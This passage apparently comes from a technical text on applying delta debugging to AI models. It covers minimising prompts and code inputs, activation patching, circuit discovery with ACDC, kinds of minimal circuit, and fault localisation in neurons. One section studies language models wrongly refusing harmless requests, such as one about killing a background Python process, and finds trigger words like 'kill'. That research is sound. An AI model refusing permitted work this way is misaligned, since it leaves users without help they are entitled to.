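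People could not do the same. Their score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the remnants. They preferred a remnant to an equally short version made by deleting random words only 54% of the time.

These were small networks, each trained for one task. Two later studies ran ddmin on models that analyse computer code, where it is easier to say what a model should be looking at. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, studied models that detect security vulnerabilities. They shortened each vulnerable program for as long as the model still called it vulnerable, then checked whether the remnant still contained the vulnerability. The test function accepted only code that compiled and had no new bugs. For the graph neural network, one of the three types of model they tested,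 the results were:

| Programs | Vulnerable programs detected | Detected, with the bug still in the remnant |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, simple generated programs | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet, a synthetic test suite | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| Real code from GitHub | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The bug in one program was a line that copied 11 items into a space for 10. Another of the models still classified the program as vulnerable after ddmin had deleted that line. The gap was largest on the simple generated programs, which probably have more accidental patterns for a model to learn.

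Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification*, tested a model called Code2Vec that guesses a function's name from its contents. ddmin reduced an Android function of several lines to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and the model still predicted the correct name, `onCreate`. ddmin had removed everything specific to Android, and the model needed only a call to another function of the same name. Across four models, ddmin removed between 61% and 94% of the tokens it was allowed to remove. Inputs could be shortened about as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was correct, so a short remnant doesn't indicate that a prediction is wrong.

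### Minimising prompts in 2026

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ddmin to the prompts of large language models to find the words that make a model refuse harmless requests. In one example, ddmin reduces "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". A small judge model classifies each response as a refusal or not, and it disagreed with human labels on 6 of 400 responses. Finding a fragment took an average of about 14 calls to the model under test.

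*Few-shot prompts*, which show the model worked examples of a task, are a harder case because the model's output is longer. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, took a prompt of 1,749 characters that shows how to turn descriptions of Python functions into lists of logical constraints. They minimised it for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at temperature zero and at 0.5, which makes the output more random. The test function used all three outcomes:

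- A candidate *preserved* the behaviour, which corresponds to "fail" in ddmin, if the model produced the original constraints for two test tasks and did so again when rerun.
- It *lost* the behaviour if the model no longer produced the required expressions.
- It was *unresolved* if the expressions differed from the original ones or changed when rerun.

On average, ddmin removed 65% of the characters, ranging from 38% for Mistral Small 24B to 87% for Llama 3.3 70B. It kept labels (such as "P1") and the text of the constraints more often than explanations of how one example related to the next.

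The shortest remnants often failed on other models. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens, but the other models averaged only about 49% accuracy with them at temperature zero. The roughly 90 tokens left for Gemma 2 9B gave an average of 97%. A remnant can thus rely on what one model already tends to do. It may also be specific to the test tasks, since there were only two and the search can remove words that a third task would need.

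### A model answers anything

Programs reject most malformed input. If ddmin cuts an HTML tag or a C function in half, the program usually reports an error or ignores the fragment, so the original failure doesn't occur and ddmin restores the deleted part. This keeps the search close to inputs the program was written to handle. A language model, however, accepts any sequence of tokens and always returns something. In the weeds example, "me how garden weeds" counted as a pass. The tester has to add a rule to keep the search near real questions.

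ddmin requires the empty input to pass, meaning that it must not produce the behavior under study. But a model that has to choose one of three labels will choose one even for an empty sentence, and it may be the label under study. ddmin could then delete every word without showing which ones mattered. The tester should therefore run the model on the empty input first.

One remedy is to add the missing rule to the test function. Suneja and colleagues did this by requiring code that compiles. Rabin and colleagues required code that the model's own software could parse, and only 37 of about 351 candidates per function qualified for Code2Vec. For ordinary text, a tester could treat ungrammatical candidates as unresolved. The search for the refused question might then end with "tell me how to kill", which is easier to understand than "how kill". However, the tester can no longer assume that the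 model needs every remaining word, since some may only satisfy the grammar rule.

A second remedy is to delete meaningful units. Zhou and colleagues remove whole sentences first and split a sentence into words only when it is the last one left. *SkillReducer* (2026) deletes clauses from the descriptions an AI agent uses to pick a skill, and checks that the agent still picks the right one. For programming languages and file formats, *hierarchical delta debugging* uses a grammar to remove whole branches of the input's structure.

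Structure helps with ordinary programs too. Kumbhakern and Gopinath's *AutoDiDact* (2026) reduced a 95-kilobyte C program that crashed a compiler. Deleting bytes without regard to structure took 232,803 tests and left 45,061 bytes, none of which could be removed on its own without losing the crash. Their tool needed 3,023 tests and left 151 bytes. It works out the structure without a grammar, for example by inserting a space at many places and inferring a boundary between two units wherever the failure survives. This depends on the program rejecting a space in the middle of a word. A language model would often tolerate one, so the method may not work on prompts.

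### Deciding when the output is still the same

Unlike a crash, a model's output can change gradually, so the tester has to decide how much change is acceptable. In the `onCreate` example, the model's score for the correct name fell from 1.0 to 0.46 as the function shrank, then rose to 0.86 after further deletions and ended at 0.79. Rabin and colleagues required only that the prediction stay the same. If they had required a score above 0.5, ddmin would have rejected the step at 0.46 and might never have reached the shorter versions that followed. The choice often matters less than it did here, because many of their predictions stayed confident until one last deletion changed them.

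For longer answers, requiring identical text is usually too strict. Alfageeh and colleagues compare logical constraints instead, and Zhou and colleagues use a judge model, but each method works for only one kind of output.

Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, sometimes even at temperature zero. If a prompt fails in 30% of runs, a single run of a shortened prompt that fails just as often would miss the failure 70% of the time, and ddmin would wrongly put the deleted words back. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no failure drops to 3%. But if one failure in ten runs is enough to accept a shortened prompt, one that fails only 2% of the time has an 18% chance of being accepted. Requiring two failures lowers this to 1.6%, but the test then rejects 15% of shortened prompts that fail as often as the original.

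Errors also accumulate, because ddmin never restores words after accepting a deletion. If a search tests 100 candidates that each have a 1.6% chance of being wrongly accepted, it has an 80% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. Alfageeh and colleagues reran only the candidates that had matched the first time, which makes wrong deletions less likely but leaves some unnecessary words in the prompt. Even so, when they ran each final prompt ten more times at temperature zero, two of the six models did not always reproduce the original result.

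### A different failure, or one of several

The shortened input may cause a different failure from the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt saw this when they fed random characters to the text formatter NROFF. When they counted any crash, one input of 1,000 characters shrank to 2, but those 2 triggered a different bug. When they also required the program to crash in the same place, after the same chain of function calls, 60 characters remained.

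The same thing happened in the weeds example. The original refusal was a fault because the question was about gardening, but ddmin deleted "garden weeds", and refusing the remaining "how to kill" may well be correct. The test function checked only whether the model refused, not whether the refusal was wrong. Some fragments that Zhou and colleagues found, such as "obtain drugs", have the same problem. A stricter test could ask a second model whether the shortened request is still harmless, and count the candidate as unresolved if the answer is no.

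An input can also contain several independent causes. If the model also refused every text with the word "weeds", the second test would have failed, and ddmin would have ended with "weeds" after six tests. The tester would not learn about "how" and "kill". The Mozilla page likewise contained several selection lists, and ddmin returned only one. Programmers can fix the first bug and run ddmin again. A user who can't change the model can remove the first trigger from the prompt and repeat the search on the rest. This can still miss causes, because words can interact. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding words can turn a refusal into an answer, and that a fragment may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt did.

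### Is a nonsensical remnant a fact about the model?

One could dismiss a remnant such as "did" as an artefact, because nobody trained the model on one-word questions, it had no way to decline to answer, and the search was designed to find odd inputs that left the answer unchanged.

There is good evidence that the model is at least partly responsible. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about the remnants while still answering normal inputs. The same method then reduced the question about Tesla to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on such remnants rose from 32 to 52. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such benefit. The vulnerability detectors are even stronger evidence, because their remnants were valid programs that someone could have written, so a detector that still reports a vulnerability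 after the bug is gone is wrong about a realistic input.

However, a remnant shows only which words are *sufficient* for the output. If a prompt contains two clues that each lead to the same answer, ddmin deletes one, even if the model used both in the original run. Similarly, Code2Vec may have used the Android-specific parts of the function when they were present, even though it produced the same output without them.

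The tester can change only the surviving words in the original prompt to find out whether they mattered there. Zhou and colleagues had a language model replace each fragment with a more neutral phrase, such as "terminate" for "kill". Averaged over six models, this ended 86% of the wrong refusals in XSTest, a collection of short prompts, and 52% in OR-Bench, whose prompts are about twice as long. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 64% of the refusals in OR-Bench. The fragments therefore often mattered in their original context, but many of the longer prompts probably contained other triggers that ddmin had deleted.

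## Delta debugging of internal states: finding the activations that cause an output

After finding that the words "how" and "kill" trigger a refusal, a researcher can look for the activations that carry their effect to the output. This means applying delta debugging to the state in the middle of a run instead of to the input, as Zeller did with ordinary programs in 2002. The method takes a run that fails and a similar run that works, copies values from one into the other, and narrows down which values cause the failure.

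### One variable in a compiler

Version 2.95.2 of the GNU C compiler, GCC, crashed on a short function that contained the expression `z[0] + 1.0`. Deleting the `+ 1.0` avoided the crash but did not show what was wrong with the compiler, so Zeller's tool, HOWCOME, ran GCC on both versions of the function. It used the debugger GDB to stop the two runs at the same line, reached through the same chain of function calls.

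Pointers, which are variables that hold the address of another variable, make the two memories hard to compare. An address from one run usually means nothing in the other, and copying it can crash the compiler. HOWCOME therefore represents each memory as a graph, with variables as nodes and references as edges, and searches for a large part that the two graphs share. If the working run has a list of 14, 18, 20 and 22 and the failing run has 14, 15, 18 and 22, the tool finds two differences, an inserted 15 and a deleted 20. It can apply each difference to the working run separately.

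In the middle of the run, as GCC began to optimise the code, the tool found 871 differing nodes among about 43,000. Its search keeps two sets of differences. The *passing set* can go into the working run without causing the crash, and the *failing set* causes it. At first the passing set is empty and the failing set contains all 871. The search then does the following:

1. It divides the differences that are only in the failing set into two groups.
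2. It copies the passing set plus one group into the working run and resumes. If GCC crashes in the same place, this becomes the new failing set. If GCC compiles the file, it becomes the new passing set.
3. It tests the failing set without one of the groups and updates the sets in the same way.
4. If every test is unresolved, it tries smaller groups.
5. It stops when the difference between the two sets is 1-minimal.

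The first test overwrote 436 variables at once, which Zeller calls "a rather insane thing to do". GCC stopped with an error message about its inconsistent state, so the test was unresolved, as was the test of the other half. Smaller groups worked, and after 44 tests a single node remained, an addition operator in the tree GCC uses to represent the program.

Shortly before the crash, the two runs differed in 1,224 nodes, and 15 tests narrowed these to one pointer. It made part of the tree point back to itself. With the one difference at the start of the run, the name of the input file, this gives a *cause-effect chain*:

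1. GCC receives the file that contains `+ 1.0`.
2. Its tree therefore contains an extra addition.
3. The tree later contains a loop.
4. A function that walks through the tree never reaches the end, and GCC crashes.

If every test clearly passed or failed, the search would be a binary search and need about ten tests at either point. Unresolved tests account for most of the 44. Zeller also tried the tool on four other programs, including `sample`, and it always isolated a single difference in at most 42 tests.

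Zeller compared the runs at more points and traced the loop to seven lines of GCC that rewrite $(a+b)\times c$ as $a\times c + b\times c$. These lines used the same piece of the tree for both copies of $c$. This step required a person's judgement because the tool could not distinguish the legitimate extra addition from the erroneous loop.

### Activation patching

The equivalent experiment on a neural network is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

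1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but a hook replaces the output of one component with its value from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried information about which landmark the text names. To measure partial effects, researchers use the logit difference LD, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and normalise it:

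$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Paris" leads by 4 in the clean run and trails by 3 in the corrupted one. If it leads by 1.2 in the patched run, the effect is (1.2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.6, so the patch restored 60% of the difference.

| | GCC | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar inputs | The same file with and without `+ 1.0` | "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" |
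| Where to copy | One line, reached through the same function calls | One component, at one or more tokens |
| How to match the states | Find a common part of two graphs | Use the same layer, token and entry |
| How to copy | Debugger commands | A hook |
| Possible results | The same crash, a normal exit or something else | A number, usually between 0 and 1 |

Matching states is much easier in a network than in a program. If the two prompts have equally many tokens, every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other, and there are no pointers to translate. If the lengths differ, this one-to-one match no longer holds. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting models that score answers, copies activations only at the positions that both texts have. This runs without errors, but the tenth word of one answer may play a different role from the tenth word of another.

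Judging the result is harder, because a network has no unresolved runs. Zeller describes the rest of the program as a filter, since GCC itself rejected most senseless combinations of values. A transformer has no such filter and accepts any activations. Suppose the patched run gives "Paris" a score of 2, "Rome" 1 and "banana" 9. The formula gives an effect of 0.57, although the model would answer "banana". A researcher can add a filter, for example by discarding runs in which neither city is among the top tokens, but then has to choose the cutoff.

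### Choosing the pair and the direction

Comparing two runs can identify something as a cause only if that thing differs between them, as Zeller notes for programs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why this matters when choosing prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language. Comparing versions that end with "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates where the model selects which fact to recall. The first comparison misses components that only recognise that the next word should be a place, because they behave the same way with either landmark.

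The direction of copying matters too. *Denoising* copies clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which of them are sufficient to restore the answer. *Noising* copies corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which ones the model needs. The two can give different results when causes act together:

| | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
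| Either A or B is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate joint causes with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

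Zeller's search grows a passing set while shrinking a failing one, so it may report only part of a cause. If A and B are both needed for a crash, the search may copy A, see no crash and add A to the passing set. Only B remains, so it reports B, which causes the crash only in a run into which A has already been copied. ddmin would report both, because it shrinks one set and has no passing set to grow.

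### From single patches to circuits

Kevin Meng and colleagues made patching well known in 2022 with *causal tracing*, which they used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored the outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs at a time. Restoring them had the strongest effect in the early and middle layers, at the subject's last token. They proposed that the model retrieves the fact there.

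Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts instead of the noise. The peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. With noise, it was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that ordinary prompts produce, but they don't conclude that the original result is false. In some arithmetic tasks, real prompts gave the sharper peak.

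There is some evidence for this in GPT-2 Small, which can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One head in the first layer detects that "John" occurs twice, which helps the model. Adding noise largely erased this head's attention pattern, and patching then made the head look harmful.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an automatic search for circuits, which are parts of a network that can perform a task by themselves. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, replacing the value passed along each connection with the value from the corrupted run. If the output probabilities change by less than a threshold, it removes the connection permanently. This is close to delta debugging, except that ACDC tests connections one at a time rather than in large groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu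 and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,581 connections between the heads and MLPs of the language model Pythia-1.4b.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that still works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a tiny network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The network combines six nodes with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1:

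$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$. A removed node counts as 0, and a circuit works if it still outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind | Definition | Example | Tests for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six nodes | About $\log_2 n$ |
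| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Up to about $n^2/2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | $n$, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | Up to $2^n$ by trying every subset |

Local minimality has the same definition as Zeller's 1-minimality. A locally minimal circuit can still contain a smaller circuit that works. For example, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together from the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which works alone. The set $v_1$ to $v_5$ is an even worse case. Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of quasi-minimality, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it.

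A search that tries one node at a time can easily get stuck there. If it tries $v_6$ first, it removes that node and then can remove nothing else. ddmin also tests groups on their own, so it would try $v_1, v_2, v_3$ first and reach $v_1$ within four tests, though it isn't guaranteed to do this well in general.

Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 connections. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 17 tests, while a single pass over the connections takes 80,581. To guarantee local minimality, the search must repeat the pass until nothing changes, which could take up to 3.2 billion tests.

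A single pass is enough for the much stronger subset-minimality if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. To see why, suppose the pass ends with circuit $C$, but a smaller circuit $C'$ inside it also works. Take a component $c$ that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tried to remove $c$, the remaining components included all of $C'$, so by monotonicity they would have worked. The search would then have removed $c$, but $c$ is in $C$, a contradiction.

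The XOR network is not monotonic, because $v_1$ works alone but fails when $v_2$ is added. Neural networks fail the condition whenever one component counteracts another. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) give an example by applying delta debugging directly to the internal units of image classifiers. They set units in one of the last layers to zero for as long as the predicted class stays the same. When a classifier's last step only adds up the units' contributions, they test each unit once and state that the result is 1-minimal.

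That holds only if no unit counts against the predicted class. Suppose three units add 3, 2 and −4 to that class's lead over the runner-up, for a total of 1. Removing the first would make the lead −2, and removing the second would make it −1, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the lead to 5. Now either of the other two could be removed, but the search has already passed them. Repeating the pass would fix this.

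The explanations can still be useful. Khadka and colleagues used the surviving units to map the important parts of 1,000 chest X-rays, then compared the maps with regions that radiologists had marked. The overlap score was 0.263, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.181.

Hadad and colleagues make the test monotonic by making it stricter. The circuit must work for every input in a continuous range, and for every value the removed components can take in such a range. They also assume that the network can reach any mixture of activations from different inputs, which is a strong assumption because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

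No finite number of runs can confirm such a requirement, so they use verification software, which calculates bounds that hold for the whole range. On a 31-neuron network that reads handwritten digits, the ordinary search took 0.3 seconds and kept 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of its circuits worked throughout a small range around the tested images. The verified search took ten minutes and kept 15.8 neurons, and all of its circuits worked throughout that range. The largest network they tried had 72 components, so the method is far from ready for language models.

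### Backup components and interchangeable circuits

Some heads do little until another head is disabled. In the task about John and Mary, *name mover* heads copy the right name to the output. If a researcher disables one, a backup head partly replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally raises the score of "Mary" by 2 would lower the score by only 0.6, and the head would look less than a third as important as it is. The remaining effect is often still large enough to notice.

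Redundancy also makes a search's result depend on chance. When two connections are interchangeable, the search keeps only one, just as ddmin keeps only one of two sufficient clues in a prompt. Makou and colleagues measured how much circuits vary for this and other reasons. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three draws from each of these five sources in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

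In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits found from different samples of words in the same frequency band shared only 38% of their connections on average (as a share of all connections in either). Two circuits for different bands shared 37%, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently. All these circuits retained most of the model's accuracy, and they worked as well on new words from the same band as on the words used to find them.

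Makou and colleagues then checked whether the connections found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on the band itself. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did nearly everything the full circuits did. They call this *phantom specialization*, because the circuits look different but perform the same computation.

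The tests can detect real differences. When small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure showed that they used different components for each rule. A grammar test gave results similar to those of the copying task. But the study covers only small models and simple tasks, and it compares whole heads and MLPs, so it could miss specialisation inside them.

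Researchers who talk about "the" circuit for a task are therefore often describing one of many. A practical remedy is to run the search several times and keep the connections that most runs find. This takes a lot of compute, and the whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours. A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

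### States the network never produces by itself

Every patch creates a state that the network did not compute. The value that the researcher substitutes for the original activation determines how far this state departs from a normal one.

The crudest replacement for an activation is zero. Khadka and colleagues call zero a natural reference value because it represents the absence of activation. That is reasonable for a unit whose activations are never negative, since zero then means the unit detected nothing. Zero has no such meaning in most parts of a transformer, and *reward-lens* warns that zeroing a component creates an unusual state by design. The average activation over many texts is somewhat better. The activation from a similar prompt is usually best, because the network has produced that value before.

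The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit appears to work. In the copying task, circuits did well when Makou and colleagues set the rest of the network to values from a corrupted prompt. When they used zeros instead, the larger models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

Values from real prompts can still form an impossible combination, such as one head's output from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another's from a prompt about the Colosseum. The problem is worst when a researcher copies only one direction of an activation vector. Suppose part of a network outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, which is 0 for both landmarks, so this part of the network does not affect the choice between "Paris" and "Rome".

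Now the researcher copies the strength along the diagonal direction $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ from the clean state $(1, 0)$ into the corrupted state $(-1, 0)$. The patched state is

$$(-1, 0) + \big(u\cdot(2, 0)\big)\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),$$

apart from rounding. The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the output may change with it. It looks as if the network stores the landmark along the diagonal, although it never uses that direction to tell the two prompts apart. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. A search that tries many directions and picks the one with the largest effect is especially likely to find such a direction. One safeguard is to copy the whole vector as well. Here that gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the mistake.

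### When much of the state decides the outcome

Zeller warns that delta debugging may take many tests and still fail to narrow down a difference if a large part of the state determines the result. The typical examples are numerical and cryptographic programs. A neural network is a numerical program, so the warning seems to apply to it.

Delta debugging has a less favourable starting point in a transformer than in GCC, where about 2% of the variables differed between the two runs. Changing one word in a transformer's input changes nearly every activation at that token and many at later ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream alone contains 655,360 numbers per token across its 80 layers.

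When a feature is distributed over several numbers, copying just one of them may not restore the answer. Suppose the "French" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the clean state is (3, 4), with a strength of 5, and the corrupted state is (0, 0). Copying only the first number gives a strength of 1.8, and copying only the second gives 3.2. If a later neuron responds only above 4, copying either one alone doesn't restore the answer. If a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 numbers and the answer changes once half its strength is back, ddmin ends with an arbitrary 500 numbers that are no more important than the 500 it dropped.

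Zeller's search between two runs would be more misleading. Because no test is ever unresolved, it would reach a single number in only about ten tests, but that number would change the result only because 499 others had already been copied. A researcher can detect this by copying that number alone, which restores 0.1% of the strength. It is better to copy the feature's strength along its direction, which is a single value. Delta debugging can therefore work on a distributed representation if the researcher already knows the right directions, but it can't find them by narrowing down individual activations.

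Narrowing over whole components avoids some of this, since a head or MLP keeps many numbers together, but the circuit can still be large. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) studies a transformer that predicts radar signals from a person's recorded movements. It looks for the parts that make the predictions follow the Doppler law, which relates the frequency shift of a radar echo to speed. The resulting circuit recovered 91% of the agreement with the law, but it needed half of the model's 18 heads and MLPs. This is one small model, but it performs the kind of numerical task Zeller had in mind.

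Copying a sequence requires a smaller share of the network. ACDC kept on average 2.8% of the connections in Pythia-1.4b, and the resulting circuits still predicted the right word in 88% of cases. This is strong evidence that much of the network is unnecessary for this task. But 2.8% is about 2,250 connections, each carrying a vector of 2,048 numbers, whereas Zeller's programmer had to look at one pointer. The share was larger in smaller models, up to 31% in Pythia-70m, which is not good at the task.

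So far, researchers have found small circuits mostly for narrow tasks with an obvious second prompt and a one-word answer. These results suggest that Zeller's warning does not rule out the method for language models, but they are weak evidence about behaviour such as giving bad medical advice, where it is hard to identify the closest working run.

### Comparing two versions

Delta debugging can also compare two versions of a program on the same input. In 1999, Zeller used it on a release of the GDB debugger that no longer worked with one of its graphical interfaces. The search applied groups of changes to the old release, tested the results and found the one responsible change among 178,000 changed lines. With a neural network, researchers can similarly copy weights from a new version into an old one, for example one layer at a time, and see when the new behaviour appears. This works only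 if the two versions have the same architecture, and it makes most sense if developers trained one from the other, because otherwise the same neuron may do unrelated things in each. Even then, the search is harder than with code because programmers change only some lines, whereas further training can slightly change almost every weight. A mixture of old and new layers also always runs, even if it makes little sense. A difference between the versions may also be unimportant. A 2024 study by Curt Tigges and others, cited by Makou and colleagues, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that individual components came and went while the algorithm they carried out stayed much the same.

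## Deciding what counts as a fault and checking a repair

Activation patching can show that an activation caused an answer, but not that the activation was wrong. A cause need not be an error, as Zeller's example of the e-mail virus shows. Recognising an error requires a specification. Without a formal one, "there are no errors, only surprises", and a person has to decide whether each surprise is welcome.

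In the GCC case, a programmer could see that the loop was an error because a tree must not contain one. Researchers can often recognise when a neural network fails because they know the final answer should be, for example, "Paris". But they have no comparable rule for the activation vectors that lead to the answer, because training leaves no record of what the numbers in them should be.

### Assertions and inferred invariants

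Programmers can write rules about a program's state into the code as *assertions*, which stop the program if a rule is broken. In `sample`, an assertion that the size equals the number of values the user typed would stop the run before sorting begins.

Some assertions work for neural networks too. Every activation should be a finite number, and a token's attention weights should add up to 1. These checks can catch a badly written kernel, but a model can pass them all and still give the wrong capital of France. An assertion about meaning, such as "on French text, the French feature has a strength above 4", requires a known feature direction and a reason to think a correct answer depends on it.

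Most programs contain few assertions. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) presents Daikon, a tool that infers rules from a program's runs to make up for this. Daikon records the variables at the start and end of each routine and tests a long list of candidate *invariants*, such as "`x` never changes", "`x` lies between `a` and `b`" or "`y` is a linear function of `x`". One counterexample eliminates a candidate. Daikon reports the remaining candidates if the runs provided enough data to test them.

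One test program adds up the `N` numbers in an array. From 100 runs on random arrays, Daikon found that the result equals the sum of the array, as the textbook specifies. It also found that `N` equals the array's length, a condition the program needs but the textbook left out. But it also reported that `N` lies between 7 and 13, which was true only of the test arrays.

Inferred invariants describe what a program does, which may not be what it should do. In `sample`, the size equals `argc` in every run, including those with correct output. Daikon would therefore report the defect as an invariant, and the failing run would satisfy it.

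Applying Daikon to activations raises further problems. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables, and the 7,168 numbers in Kimi K3's residual stream form 25.7 million pairs at every layer and token. Daikon's rules also relate at most three numeric variables, while a distributed feature may involve a thousand. In a failing run, every activation could be within its usual range even though the combination never occurs in good runs.

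*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) presents a closer counterpart for networks whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero. Each such neuron is either on or off, and the method looks for on/off patterns that guarantee a particular output. In the paper's small example, the first two neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Whenever the first is on and the second is off, the network chooses class 1.

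They also studied one of 45 networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones. It has 300 neurons and chooses between five instructions, such as "strong left". They used 384,221 example situations to learn a pattern in the fifth layer that leads to "clear of conflict" and covers 109,417 of those situations. Verification software needed two rounds of added conditions before it could prove a rule based on the pattern, which took less than five minutes. Experts on the system confirmed that some of the method's rules were valid and new to them.

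Unlike Daikon's invariants, a proved rule also holds for untested inputs. But the experts still had to judge whether the network's behaviour was right. The method is also hard to apply to current language models, which are much larger and mostly use smooth activation functions with no clear "off" state.

### Asking a person whether each step is right

In *algorithmic debugging*, which Ehud Shapiro introduced in 1982, the programmer supplies the specification one answer at a time. The debugger displays a routine's inputs and result, and the programmer says whether the result is correct. If a routine gave a wrong result but every routine it called gave a correct one, the defect is in the routine itself. In `sample`, the sorting routine received 11, 14 and 0 with a size of 3 and correctly put the 0 first. The main routine still printed the wrong numbers, so the defect must be in the main routine.

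Binary search could find the first bad layer in an 80-layer network in about seven checks, if someone could tell whether a given vector was right. People can sometimes tell once a tool has translated the vector into text. For example, when the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian although nothing in an English prompt called for it, a reader could tell that something had gone wrong.

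However, a person may expect the wrong steps. Kamath and colleagues were wrong about how the model checks the colour of a banana. Someone who shared their expectation of a "yellow" step could have marked a correct run as faulty. There may also be no first bad layer, because many layers can each contribute a little to a wrong answer.

### Ranking neurons by suspicion

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs no judgement about intermediate states, only a list of which runs passed and which failed. It ranks the lines of a program by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this to neurons, counting a neuron as "executed" when its activation exceeds a threshold. One of their three formulas, called Tarantula, is

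$$\text{suspiciousness} = \frac{a_f/F}{a_f/F + a_s/S},$$

where $F$ and $S$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, and $a_f$ and $a_s$ count those in which the neuron was active. A neuron that is active in 60 of 100 failures and 180 of 900 successes scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that it is active equally often in both. The defective line in `sample` would score only 0.5, because it runs every time.

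To test the ranking, Eniser and colleagues took images that small networks classified correctly and altered them slightly to make the suspicious neurons more active. On one network for handwritten digits, targeting the most suspicious neuron reduced accuracy to between 16% and 26%, depending on the formula, compared with 59% for a random neuron. On networks for colour photographs, one of the three formulas did no better than choosing neurons at random.

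These neurons can disrupt a correct answer, but that doesn't show that they caused the original mistakes. A neuron that detects smudged digits would be active in many failures without being at fault. The researchers did not adjust the suspicious neurons to see whether the mistakes went away. Their method also assumes that the fault lies in the trained weights and, as *DeepLocalize* (2021) points out, does not look for errors in the network's structure.

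### Neuron coverage

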